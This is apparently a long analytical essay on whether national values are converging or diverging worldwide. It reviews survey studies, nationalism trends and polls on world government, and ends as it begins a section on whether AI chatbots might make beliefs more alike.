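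Early modernization theorists would expect national averages to converge as countries industrialize. In Inglehart and Welzel's version, gaps can widen while growth is uneven, but security and education should push rich countries in the same direction wherever they are. If Eisenstadt is right, equally rich countries can keep very different values. Huntington's theory implies that values cluster by religion and region, with the West distinct from other regions. The theories' predictions differ most for rich societies outside the West, such as Hong Kong and South Korea, so these are the most informative cases.

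### Measuring the distance between countries

The fullest test so far is Jackson and Medvedev's 2024 study. Talhelm (2026) has since built a new theory of modernization on it in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* Jackson and Medvedev used the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in the survey at least twice between 1981 and 2022. The survey draws a new sample each time, so it tracks countries, not individuals. Most of the 1,011 questions in its combined file appeared in only a few of the seven rounds, or waves. Jackson and Medvedev kept 40 that concern values and appeared in all seven. Some of these ask for a yes or no and others for a rating from 1 to 10, so they converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1.

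They then worked out each country's average answer to each question in each wave. Their first measure, *value variation*, is the standard deviation of those averages, which is roughly how far a typical country lies from the mean. If it rises, countries are spreading out on that question.

The second measure, *value distinctiveness*, is the distance between a single country's average and the global median, taken over all the questions. For example, on the third-wave question about whether children should learn hard work, the median was 0.55 and Albania's average was 0.57, so Albania's distance on that question was 0.02. If distinctiveness rises in most countries, they are moving away from the global median.

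Both measures count every country equally, so New Zealand's five million people have as much weight as India's 1.4 billion. The results describe national cultures and could differ from the trend among the world's people.

### Where countries moved apart

Values diverged on both measures. Value variation rose on 27 of the 40 questions, and most countries ended further from the global median than they began.

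Countries diverged most on seven questions, all about personal freedom. Six are about whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and the seventh is about whether children should learn obedience. From the first wave to the last, variation between countries rose by 141 percent on homosexuality, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on obedience. Countries diverged faster on questions more closely related to Welzel's emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match). A question's connection with religion and tradition made no clear difference.

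Support for emancipative values on these questions rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. After weighting countries by population, critics of Welzel's democratic forecast similarly found that emancipative values did not rise among the countries that might still have become democracies in the 1990s. Leaving out India and China did not change this result.

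How much this matters for a common authority depends on what the authority would do. Wendt's minimal world state could leave these questions to national law. A world government that enforced one list of individual rights would have to rule on several of them, and it would face more disagreement now than in 1981.

### How everyone can liberalize while values diverge

Canada and Hong Kong grew richer at a similar pace, from about $25,000 per person in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Over those years, Canadians' average rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 5.4 to 7.7 on a ten-point scale, while Hong Kong's rose from 3.6 to 5.0. Both societies became more accepting, but the gap between them widened from 1.8 points to 2.7. Studies can therefore find either liberalization or divergence in the same figures, depending on whether they measure the direction of change within each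 society or the gap between societies.

Three more comparisons from the same data show how differently gaps can develop. The Australian and Pakistani figures come from each country's first and latest surveys, and the two countries were first surveyed in different years.

| Question | Earlier answers | Later answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | Canada 0.49, Hong Kong 0.29 | Canada 0.74, Hong Kong 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
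| Is divorce justifiable? (0 to 1) | Australia 0.45, Pakistan 0.10 | Australia 0.74, Pakistan 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Is obedience important in a child? | Australia 39%, Pakistan 32% | Australia 18%, Pakistan 49% | 7 to 31 points |
| Is responsibility important in a child? | Canada 53%, Hong Kong 19% | Canada 47%, Hong Kong 52% | 34 to 5 points |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience, which is harder for modernization theory to explain than a difference in speed. Canada and Hong Kong, however, converged to nearly the same level on responsibility. Talhelm cites Hong Kong's rise on this question as a sign that wealth affects different cultures differently, which may be true despite the convergence.

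The widening gap over homosexuality could also be a stage in convergence, with Hong Kong following Canada's path after a delay. Both places' ratings rose by about half, and Hong Kong's rating in 2020 was a little below Canada's twenty years earlier. The gap could widen while Canada's rating is rising quickly, then close once Canada has no room left to rise. If each kept up its pace, Canada would reach the top of the scale around 2041, when the gap would be about 0.40, and Hong Kong would reach it around 2095. Neither is likely to rise so steadily, but twenty years of data from two places are too little to tell a lasting difference from a long delay.

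### Wealth, neighbours and religion

Jackson and Medvedev also tested whether average income, inequality, distance from the equator, involvement in globalization, or political rights predicted how distinctive a country was. Only income did, with richer countries lying further from the global median. The link was clear within Europe, but they could not detect one within Asia or Africa.

They suggest that rising wealth may have led Western countries to adopt emancipative values without having the same effect in most others. This would be a serious problem for Inglehart and Welzel, whose theory is supposed to apply everywhere. But distinctiveness measures distance from the median in either direction. If the poorest countries in Asia were unusually traditional and the richest unusually liberal, both groups would score highly, and income would not predict the score even though richer countries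 were more liberal. The flat averages for Asia are better evidence against the theory, since many Asian countries grew much richer in this period.

When Jackson and Medvedev compared pairs of countries over the whole period, similar wealth was again the best predictor of similar values, which favours modernization theory. But geography's link with similar values strengthened, from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries with similar religions also had more similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location, as Huntington would have expected.

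Jackson and Medvedev conclude that neighbouring countries have grown more alike while the world's regions have grown apart. Their figures support the second claim better than the first. A stronger link between values and geography means that neighbours are alike compared with distant countries. This could happen because neighbours became more similar, or because regions moved apart while the countries within each stayed as different as before.

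### How large and how secure the divergence is

The most striking percentages come from the questions where answers changed most. On the average question, distinctiveness rose by only about 0.003 per wave, or 0.018 over the six intervals between the first wave and the seventh, which is about a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale. The trend was too consistent to be due to chance, but countries drifted apart slowly on most values and split widely on only a few.

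The analysis would probably have shown less divergence with fewer questions about sex, family and death, and Jackson and Medvedev accept that a different set of questions could change the result. The survey also missed some groups, such as indigenous peoples, in some countries.

The sample of countries also grew. The comparison of pairs had data from 11 countries for the first wave and 52 for the seventh, and unusual newcomers could have increased the spread without anyone changing their mind. To check this, Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with the 54 countries surveyed at least three times, the 32 surveyed at least four times and the 18 surveyed at least five times. Distinctiveness rose at about the same rate in each group. They also followed a fixed set of 33 countries through the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s and again found divergence. These checks make it unlikely that the newcomers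 created the trend, although the fixed set does not cover the 1980s.

The divergence has also slowed. On the seven most divisive questions, most of the increase in variation had happened by the fifth wave, in the second half of the 2000s, and variation then levelled off. In the fixed set of 33 countries, values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. Statistical models by Jackson and Medvedev suggest that the divergence slowed gradually over the whole period rather than stopping suddenly. Jackson and Medvedev also raise the possibility that it may have belonged to a particular time, after decolonization and the Cold War. It would be rash to assume that it will continue at its early pace.

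### Studies that find convergence or a common direction

A smaller comparison gives a more mixed answer. Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World’s National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, chose 18 countries to represent the world's cultural range and compared World Values Survey answers from 1995–1998 with those from 2010–2014, using about 30,000 people each time. They found a general shift toward the values of rich, individualist Western countries. But the distances between countries changed differently depending on the subject:

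- On the qualities parents want in their children, countries converged, mainly by moving away from religion and obedience and toward independence and responsibility.
- On moral questions such as homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide, they diverged, even though acceptance was growing.
- On the importance of religion, work, family, friends and leisure, the distances between them stayed about the same.

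The two studies have similar findings on moral questions but not on obedience, where Jackson and Medvedev found one of the largest increases in variation. The studies cover different years and countries, and with only 18 countries, a few unusual ones can change the result. Kaasa and Minkov find no basis in their data for predicting full convergence in the foreseeable future.

Researchers who measure the direction of change tend to sound more confident. Henri Santos, Michael Varnum and Igor Grossmann examined 51 years of data on individualist habits and values from 78 countries. The Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World* reports that most of the countries were becoming more individualist, including many outside the West, though national differences remained. According to Talhelm, China was one of five countries out of 53 where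 individualist values declined. This shared direction does not conflict with Jackson and Medvedev's findings, for the same reason that the Canadian and Hong Kong figures do not conflict with each other.

Some of the best recent evidence for convergence concerns schooling. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (White and Muthukrishna, 2026) compared more and less educated people in 95 countries, using answers from 268,992 people surveyed between 2005 and 2022. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. In general, the more educated people were, the closer their values, beliefs and behaviour were to those of Western Europe and the English-speaking countries. More educated people were not significantly closer to China, Russia or India. LSE's summary of the research, *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide*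 (2026), adds that educated people were significantly closer to the United States in 70 percent of countries. Russians with little education were very distant from Americans, but those with degrees were much closer.

People with higher incomes did not show the same pattern, which supports Duch and Taylor's view that education matters more than economic security. But schooling spread across the world during the same decades that national values moved apart. Perhaps Western values changed even faster than schooling could bring other countries closer to them. People who already hold Western values may also be more likely to go to university, in which case opening more universities would do less to change a country's values. Comparing graduates with non-graduates cannot show whether this is the case.

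### Value change inside the European Union

If contact and common institutions make countries' values more alike, the effect should be easiest to see in the European Union. Its members trade freely with one another, their citizens can live in any member country, and its treaties list values that every member is supposed to uphold.

Plamen Akaliyski found that between 1992 and 2011, countries that had belonged to the European Union for longer had values closer to those of its founders, and that new members were catching up. *A community of shared values?* (Akaliyski, Welzel and Hien, 2021) covered a longer period and reached a different result. It compared surveys from about 1990 and 2017 in 19 member states, including Britain, and scored each country's public from 0 to 100 on seven groups of values that the Union promotes, among them personal freedom, ethnic tolerance, gender equality and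 liberal democracy.

Average support rose by 6.9 points, but the average distance between two members grew by 2.1 points, from 9.8. Distances increased significantly on three of the seven groups and fell only on individual autonomy, which covers independence, imagination and obedience in children. Like Canada and Hong Kong, the Union's members moved in the same direction overall but grew further apart.

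The pattern followed old religious and political borders. The mainly Protestant countries of Western Europe began with the highest scores, gained the most and moved 1.8 points closer together. The formerly communist members with a Catholic or Protestant heritage moved 1.6 points further apart, and Bulgaria and Romania, the two Orthodox members in the study, moved 3 points apart. By 2017, those two were 21 points from the Protestant group. Much of Eastern Europe is therefore an exception to any general trend of neighbours growing more alike.

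Some publics also moved away from the Union's declared values. Ethnic tolerance, measured by whether people would accept Muslims, immigrants or people of another race as neighbours, fell by 27 points in Czechia and by 16 to 19 points in Lithuania, Slovakia and Hungary. It rose by 15 points in Slovenia.

The gaps may be even larger than the figures show. Akaliyski and colleagues point out that the Protestant countries have nearly reached the top of the scale on some questions, so the survey can no longer measure much further change there. If people in those countries have taken up newer causes, such as animal welfare, the old questions would show other countries catching up on the original values but miss the new disagreement.

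The findings depend on which values a study includes. *Convergence or divergence?*, by van Houwelingen, Akaliyski and colleagues, found that over the same period 18 member states diverged on sexual freedom but converged on redistribution and cosmopolitan values. An earlier study by van Houwelingen and two co-authors found that between 2002 and 2016 members diverged in their attitudes to gay people and to immigration. They converged only in their attitude to the Union itself, because distrust of it spread.

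### Rival blocs and rival values

*Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel 2020) compares members of the European Union with countries that stayed outside it, following emancipative values in 46 European and formerly Soviet countries between 1990 and 2014. In each country's first survey, Russians scored about the same as Belgians, and Belarusians scored higher than the French or Italians. Poland scored lower than Turkey and Kyrgyzstan. No one could have predicted from these scores alone which countries would later join the Union.

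Over the following two decades, emancipative values rose in every member state except Finland and Greece. They fell in every member of the Eurasian Economic Union, the Russian-led bloc that also includes Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Akaliyski and Welzel argue that people came to see these values as distinctively Western. Western leaders promoted them as part of a common identity, while the Russian government presented itself as the defender of traditional family life and religion. The split occurred even though Russia's output per person more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2011.

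This supports Tomlinson's and Huntington's view that contact can make people emphasize what sets them apart. If people identify a set of values with one side in a rivalry, its success there can give the other side a reason to reject it. A campaign to spread common values as the basis for a world authority could then increase resistance to both the values and the authority.

It is less clear that membership itself changed people's minds. Most countries that joined had a Catholic or Protestant heritage and most that stayed out did not, so the effect of membership is hard to separate from that of heritage. People in Norway, Switzerland and Iceland, which never joined, support the Union's declared values more strongly than people in the average member state.

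### Why development might increase differences

Talhelm suggests that modernization sometimes gives people resources that they use according to the values they already have. The usual view is that money, cities and technology change everyone in the same way. On Talhelm's account, poor societies may resemble each other because poverty leaves them few choices, and they may grow apart as they get richer.

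His own test comes from China, where rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour, and traditional rice regions are still more collectivist than wheat regions. Talhelm measured collectivism with census figures, such as how many people live alone or in three-generation households. In 1982, the correlation between collectivism and a province's history of rice farming was 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance. By 2020, after income per person had risen from about $100 to $10,000, it was 0.38. Rice provinces had also grown slightly faster than wheat provinces, so if growth made people individualist, the difference should have shrunk. But China has only about thirty provinces, so a change of this size could be accidental.

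Defenders of modernization theory can answer that poor countries have not yet caught up with rich ones. Between 1990 and 2024, income per person grew by 1,255 percent in Vietnam and 255 percent in Britain, but the British increase was nearly three times as large in dollars. Talhelm replies that the first few thousand dollars probably change a life more than a rise from $70,000 to $80,000. He adds that countries have also become more alike in education and in the share of people living in cities.

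The seed theory could explain almost any result unless it predicts when differences should grow. Talhelm tentatively suggests that behaviour closely tied to money should converge, while attitudes and values should diverge. Divorce fits this prediction well. It generally becomes more common as countries modernize, because separate incomes make it easier to leave a marriage, but countries disagree more than they used to about whether it is justifiable.

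Development may also unify people within countries. Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel, in *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures*, compared 85 ethnic and language groups and found that development made groups within the same nation more alike. Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, used 339 national surveys and found that people in poor countries disagree with one another more than people in rich ones. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, but found that countries whose citizens agree more tend to differ more from other countries. People in Sweden and Norway largely agree on liberal values, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on different ones. People in India and South Africa are divided, and their average values are close to those of other countries.

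If schools, markets and national media first merge local cultures into a national one, convergence within countries could make the differences between countries clearer. A world authority would then face fewer distinct groups than in the past, but each would be more united and have a state to represent it.

### Hanson's reading and the next wave

People who fear a global monoculture welcome divergence. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *World Value Drift* calls the 2024 results "mildly good news". Rich Western countries have changed their values a great deal, and the rest of the world has not followed. But he still thinks there is far too little variety to correct harmful changes in values, especially since the new differences seem to have little to do with birth rates, his main concern. He also suspects that elites worldwide are closer to the Western trend than ordinary people are, and that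 ordinary people will eventually follow the elites.

White and Muthukrishna's results give the first of these suspicions some support, since graduates in most countries are closer to Western values than their compatriots are. There is less evidence for the second. Educated people in Asia and Africa have had decades to lead, and average support for emancipative values there has hardly changed. In Russia and its allies, political leaders have encouraged people to move away from those values.

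Newer data should help show whether values are converging. According to the University of Michigan Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, the eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026. European Values Study's *Cooperation agreement* (2023) sets out plans for a joint survey across Europe in 2026. Some national results are out, including diaNEOsis' report on Greece, but one country's answers cannot show whether countries are converging. The most useful comparison will be with the fifth, sixth and seventh waves, when variation on the most divisive questions had levelled off. If variation now falls because Asian and African publics have become more liberal, Inglehart and Welzel's delayed convergence will look much more plausible. Values could also converge because Western publics have become less liberal, which neither of them predicted.

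## Is nationalism reviving, and do people want a world government?

Even if national values converged, a common authority would need people to accept foreigners as fellow citizens, and recent politics suggests that many do not. Nationalist parties have grown, tariffs have risen, and the United States is leaving dozens of international bodies. But *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli 2024) reports that about seven in ten people surveyed across 17 countries supported a democratic world government with power over global problems.

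### Feelings, votes and policies

In survey research, nationalism usually means placing one's own country above all others. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, distinguishes it from patriotism, which is love of one's country, and from national pride, which people can feel without being nationalistic. In politics, nationalism is also the doctrine that each nation should govern itself, which someone can hold without feeling superior to anyone. Scotland's main nationalist party, for example, wants to leave the United Kingdom and rejoin the European Union. In *British Social Attitudes 41*, Curtice and Scholes (2024) found that supporters of Scottish independence care less than its opponents about whether a "truly Scottish" person was born in Scotland.

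Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Mader (2025), in *Can Social Identity Theory Address the Measurement Tangle*, describes a field so fragmented that scholars disagree even on whether national identity promotes cooperation or conflict. It is safer to look separately at what people feel they belong to, how they vote and what their governments do.

Nationalist politics and people's attachment to their country can move in opposite directions. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 and left in 2020. But between 2013 and 2023, the share of Britons who would rather be citizens of Britain than of any other country fell from 62 to 49 percent.

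### World citizens who keep their country

The World Values Survey has asked about national and global identity since 1981, but the question has changed twice. In a master's thesis, Hesseling (2025) analysed the answers from three periods separately.

| Years | What the survey asked | Country | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–2004 | Which do you belong to first of all: locality, region, country, continent or world? | 37% | 8% |
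| 2005–2014 | Do you see yourself as a citizen of your country? As a world citizen? | 95% | 76% |
| 2017–2022 | Do you feel close to your country? To the world? | 84% | 49% |

Because the wording changed, the differences between rows do not show a trend. In the middle row, 95 percent of people call themselves citizens of their country and 76 percent call themselves world citizens, so at least 71 percent call themselves both. Most people who identify with the world have therefore kept their national identity.

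Hesseling found that, within the three periods, identification with the world rose until about 2010 and then declined. Identification with the nation was fairly stable until 2017, after which both fell. The result for this last period is weak because the survey's seventh wave visited almost every country only once, so the estimate of change within countries relies on the few where interviews ran into another year. But national feeling did not surge in any of the three periods, as it should have if there had been a popular backlash against globalization.

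Ipsos uses a more demanding question in its annual polls for Global Nation, a group that campaigns for international cooperation. It asks more than 22,000 people in 31 countries whether they feel more like world citizens than citizens of their own country. In 2025, 31 percent agreed, slightly fewer than the year before. Hope (2025), in *Global Solidarity in 2025*, called even a small decline a warning because such attitudes usually change slowly. A year later, about 40 percent agreed overall and 57 percent agreed in India, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey finds rising support for global solidarity and cooperation*.

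A change in people's deepest loyalties is unlikely to explain a rise of nearly ten points in a year. The news probably affects people's answers, and the wording of the question certainly does. The Christian Science Monitor's *Less nationalism?* reports that in a 2016 poll by the research firm GlobeScan, a majority said they were more global citizens than national ones. But when the same poll asked people to choose their most important identity from a list of five, 52 percent chose national citizenship, according to Quartz's *People are increasingly identifying more as “global citizens” than national citizens*.

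Identifying as a global citizen may express confidence in one's own country. GlobeScan found that such identification was rising in Nigeria, China, Peru and India and falling in rich countries. The Christian Science Monitor reported one explanation, that people in developing nations felt the Western democracies were taking their countries more seriously. For someone who feels this way, support for a world authority might depend on whether it gave their country more influence or less.

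Many self-described global citizens also put their compatriots first. In the World Values Survey of 2005–2009, about 62 percent of them wanted their leaders to give priority to their own country's problems over reducing poverty in the world, according to The Conversation's *Are you more of a nationalist or a cosmopolitan?*

### Will nationalism die out with the old?

The legal scholar Ilya Somin opposes world government but thinks resistance to it may fade. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he notes that younger and better-educated people in the United States and Europe are less nationalistic than others, and that education levels are still rising, so today's nationalist surge might be one of the "last gasps of a fading past".

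British data confirm the gaps by age and education. In 2023, 70 percent of people aged 65 and over thought that a "truly British" person should have been born in Britain, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. The figure was 69 percent among people without qualifications and 44 percent among graduates.

Somin's forecast also requires people to keep their views as they age. Curtice and Scholes tested this by following people born in the same decade through four surveys. The table gives the percentage who considered it important to be born in Britain.

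| Born in the | 1995 | 2003 | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 78 | 81 | 89 | – |
| 1940s | 83 | 73 | 86 | 73 |
| 1950s | 74 | 67 | 74 | 65 |
| 1960s | 69 | 66 | 74 | 65 |
| 1970s | – | 64 | 66 | 54 |
| 1980s | – | – | 63 | 50 |
| 1990s | – | – | – | 47 |

Each generation is less concerned with birthplace than the ones before it, much as Somin would expect. But views also changed within generations. Every group became more exclusive between 2003 and 2013, then less so over the next ten years. Between 2013 and 2023, the share fell by 19 points among all adults and by an average of 11 points within the five groups present in both years, so more of the change came from people changing their minds than from older generations dying. Each figure is based on a few hundred people at most, so small differences mean little, but the groups all moved in the same direction.

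This weakens the case that nationalism will disappear as younger generations replace older ones. Young Britons may stay less nationalist than their grandparents were, but another decade like 2003–2013 could make people of all ages more nationalist.

The role of education is less clear outside Europe and the United States. In Hesseling's worldwide figures, people with more schooling identified more strongly with the world, but most of them also identified more strongly with their own country than people with the least schooling did. Schools teach national history as well as foreign languages, so education may strengthen both identities.

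In the United States, national pride seems to depend more on party than on age. An index of pride and patriotism going back to 1981 reached its lowest level in 2026 (Florida State University, 2026). Most of the decline was among Democrats of all ages, while Republicans' scores stayed high.

Falling national pride does not necessarily make people more willing to accept a world government. In Britain, pride in the way democracy works fell from 69 to 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, and pride in the country's history fell from 86 to 64 percent. Pride in its arts and literature hardly changed. Curtice and Scholes attribute part of the decline to political turmoil and economic difficulty. People disappointed by these problems may want a better national government rather than a world government.

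The British questions belong to the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats the same module on national identity in many countries. Its latest data come from 29 countries, including India, Russia and the United States. *International ISSP 2023 ‘National Identity and Citizenship’ Dataset Published* (2026), from the Institute for Social Research in Zagreb, announced the final release in March 2026. Comparing these data with earlier rounds should show whether Britain's decline is typical.

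### Nationalist parties

Nationalist parties had some of their best results ever in 2025. Alternative for Germany won 20.8 percent of the vote in February, twice its share in 2021. Chega became the second-largest party in Portugal's parliament in May, and Karol Nawrocki, the nationalist right's candidate, narrowly won Poland's presidency in June. But George Simion lost Romania's presidential run-off in May, and Geert Wilders's party fell from 37 seats to 26 in the Dutch parliament in October.

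Counting votes for nationalist parties can also miss national feeling, or make its rise look like a defeat for nationalism. In January 2025, Canada's governing Liberals trailed the Conservatives by more than 20 points. After Donald Trump imposed tariffs and talked of making Canada the 51st American state, patriotic feeling rose among Canadians, and the Liberals won the election in April.

These parties can grow even if the public does not become more nationalist. Suppose 20 percent of voters have always wanted much less immigration but vote for the main parties because they care more about taxes. If immigration becomes the main issue and a new party campaigns on it, that party can go from zero to 20 percent of the vote without anyone changing their opinion. The political scientist Stefanie Walter, whose work Hesseling cites, similarly thinks that in the backlash against globalization, existing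 attitudes have become more political and more influential.

Scholars have misjudged nationalism before. Ariely recalls in *Nationalism and Globalization* that the historian Eric Hobsbawm expected the world to become "largely supranational", while the sociologist Anthony Smith thought such predictions too optimistic. Hobsbawm wrote shortly before nationalist wars broke up Yugoslavia. In *Is nationalism on the rise?*, Bieber (2018) questioned the opposite assumption, that nationalism was growing everywhere after Brexit and Trump's first election. He concluded that nationalist politicians had become more successful and visible without a general rise in nationalist feeling, and Hesseling's results agree. The later falls in British and American national pride also fit this conclusion, but they cover only two countries.

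### Tariffs and withdrawals

The evidence for a revival is much stronger in what governments do, and this trend began before Trump's second term. The monitoring group Global Trade Alert counted 642 government actions that harmed other countries' trade in 2017, up 95 percent from 2010, according to Atlantic Sentinel's *Nationalism May Be Down, But It's Not Out* (2018). In April 2025, the United States announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country. Some governments now also want national AI models.

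The United States has also pulled out of many international institutions. In early 2025, Trump ordered withdrawals from the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council and declared that an international agreement on taxing companies had no force in the United States. BusinessDay reports that American money made up about 18 percent of the World Health Organization's funding in 2024 and 2025.

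The memorandum of January 2026 added 66 more bodies to the list of US withdrawals, but the number makes the withdrawal look larger than it is. The list in the Federal Register includes the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, the International Cotton Advisory Committee and a forum of European highway laboratories. Many of the 31 United Nations entities are departments or funds that a state cannot leave separately. For these, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. The United States keeps its seat and its veto in the Security Council.

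Other entries are more serious losses for anyone who hopes for a common authority, including the International Law Commission, which drafts international law; the UN's Peacebuilding Commission; and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments report their weapons trade. According to the memorandum, the review of further organizations is still under way. In a White House fact sheet, quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the administration accuses many of the bodies of promoting "global governance" in conflict with American sovereignty. It therefore objects partly to common authority itself, as well as to what these bodies cost.

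Few other governments have gone as far. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic preparedness agreement without the United States. A treaty protecting life in the high seas came into force in January 2026, ten days after Trump signed the memorandum. These agreements leave sovereignty largely intact, but they are evidence against a general retreat from cooperation.

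### Six versions of a world government

Ghassim and Pauli tested scholars' assumption that the public rejects world government. They surveyed about 42,000 people online between 2018 and 2021, in 17 countries that together hold 54 percent of the world's population: Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

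They randomly divided the people in each country into groups and described a different world government to each. One group read only the words "world government". Some groups read that it would be democratic, with free and fair elections or other ways for citizens to participate. Others read that it would have "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Some read about both features. In 2021, Ghassim and Pauli added versions that used the COVID-19 pandemic as the example of a global issue. Because the groups were random, differences between their answers should come from the descriptions.

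| Version of world government | Support, each country counted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| For global issues | 66% | 69% |
| For COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, for global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic, for COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

A short description raised support by about 20 points, with each country weighted equally. People seem to fear an unlimited world state much more than one they can vote for and that leaves most matters to their own country. The second kind is close to the limited world state Wendt describes, though his would control armies and need not be democratic.

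Support was highest for a democratic world government to deal with COVID-19, but this may partly reflect the choice of countries. Ghassim and Pauli tested the pandemic versions only in the ten countries of their last round. That round did not include the United States, Russia or Argentina, the three countries where support for a democratic world government for global issues was lowest.

Another weakness of the population-weighted figures is that China and India, which make up two-thirds of the population of the 17 countries, largely determine the results wherever they took part. Their samples were among the smaller ones, with roughly 600 people between them for each version. All of them were internet users, who in poorer countries tend to be richer and more urban than the rest of the population.

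Support was still broad. Between 75 and 82 percent of people in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary favoured a democratic world government for global issues, as did 56 percent in Russia. Only the United States had a majority against it, at 55 percent, and 70 percent of Americans opposed the unspecified version. Nearly a third of the American sample skipped the question, compared with 1 percent or less in every other country except Britain.

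Support for a world government tended to be higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in such countries hope to gain influence, wealth or rights, while people elsewhere fear losing them. This is plausible, but 17 countries are too few to separate the effects of four characteristics that often occur together.

A larger and more recent poll found weaker support for a related idea. Democracy Without Borders' *2026 World Parliament Survey Report* (2026) describes a September 2025 poll in which the research company Nira Data asked over 117,000 people in 101 countries about "a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". The UNPA Campaign's *Global survey reinforces case for a UN Parliamentary Assembly* (2026) reports that 40 percent were in favour, 27 percent against and 33 percent neutral. Supporters outnumbered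 opponents in 85 of the countries, according to Democracy Without Borders, which commissioned the poll and campaigns for such a parliament.

The two results are closer than they look. Ghassim and Pauli offered no neutral answer, because they thought it would be hard to distinguish from not answering. In the later poll, a third of respondents were neutral, and 60 percent of the rest were in favour. Perhaps a third of humanity has no real opinion and leans toward yes when made to choose.

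### American opinion since 1950

Bertrand Russell wrote in a 1950 essay that, according to a Gallup poll, more than half of Americans wanted a world government. Overcoming Bias quotes a similar poll result from March 1951. Asked whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including their own, 49 percent of Americans said yes and 36 percent said no.

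That is 58 percent in favour among those with an opinion. When Ghassim and Pauli surveyed Americans in 2019, 45 percent of those who answered supported a democratic world government for global issues. The earlier proposal had more support even though the question spelled out the loss of American control over American forces. The polls used different methods, so the exact difference means little, but American support has probably fallen since the early years of the nuclear age.

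The decline may not have been steady. In a 1993 telephone poll of 1,200 Americans, 58 percent thought a limited, democratic world government would be essential or helpful for enforcing the law at home and abroad. But the World Federalist Association, which campaigned for world government, paid for the poll, and the poll question stressed a benefit.

The early figures also suggest that public support may achieve little. The United States was then the strongest country in the world, and about half its people favoured a world government. American leaders built NATO instead, and the Soviet Union would have been very unlikely to accept a common authority over its army.

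### How far to trust a yes

People may claim to support global projects because it sounds generous. Researchers can check this with a list experiment. They show one group three policies and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, then ask each person only how many they support. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.0, about half the people support the sensitive policy, though nobody has had to admit it. In *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025), Fabre and colleagues used this method in the United States and four Western European countries to study support for a global climate scheme that would cost those countries money. They found no sign that people had overstated their support. That makes reported support for world government more believable too, though paying for a climate scheme is a smaller commitment than accepting a new sovereign.

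Sincere support can still be shallow. With countries weighted equally, only 17 percent of people strongly supported a democratic world government for global issues, while 28 percent "somewhat" supported it. If three-quarters of those who somewhat supported it changed their minds during a hard campaign, the majority would disappear. There is also little sign of urgent demand for reform. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found that, in the same 17 countries, most people do not consider the present system of global governance highly undemocratic.

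The questions also left out most of what opponents would talk about. Farrar (2026), in *Who wants a world Parliament?*, objects that the 101-country poll did not say whether the parliament could overrule national governments. Ghassim and Pauli mentioned the right and power to act, but not taxes, armies or what would happen to a country that lost a vote. In the 2025 Ipsos poll, 52 percent agreed that international bodies should be able to enforce solutions to problems such as pollution, but only 31 percent agreed that their own taxes should go toward solving global problems. Both figures rose in 2026, but the gap remained about 20 points.

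Supporters may also have different world governments in mind. An Indian supporter may imagine a parliament with seats in proportion to population, in which India would have about 177 of 1,000 seats and Hungary would have one. Hungarians were among the strongest supporters in the survey, but some of them probably pictured a body that would protect small nations from large ones. Negotiators would have to choose between these designs, and each choice would lose them some supporters.

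Even if most people worldwide supported a world government, well-armed states could still refuse to join. Americans and Russians were the least willing of the 17 peoples surveyed to accept a democratic world government for global issues, and their countries own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads.

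## Does AI make the world's beliefs more alike?

The main surveys of national values end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, much of humanity has begun asking the same few chatbots for facts, drafts and advice. If those chatbots give everyone similar answers, they could make people's values more alike within a few years, which decades of trade and schooling have not done. Or people could come to write alike but disagree as much as before. So it matters whether a study measures style, opinions on particular issues or deeper values.

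### A billion users and a few suppliers

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 150 million for Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. If few people use both, the two products reach about an eighth of humanity every week. Both run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Only a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the leading models.

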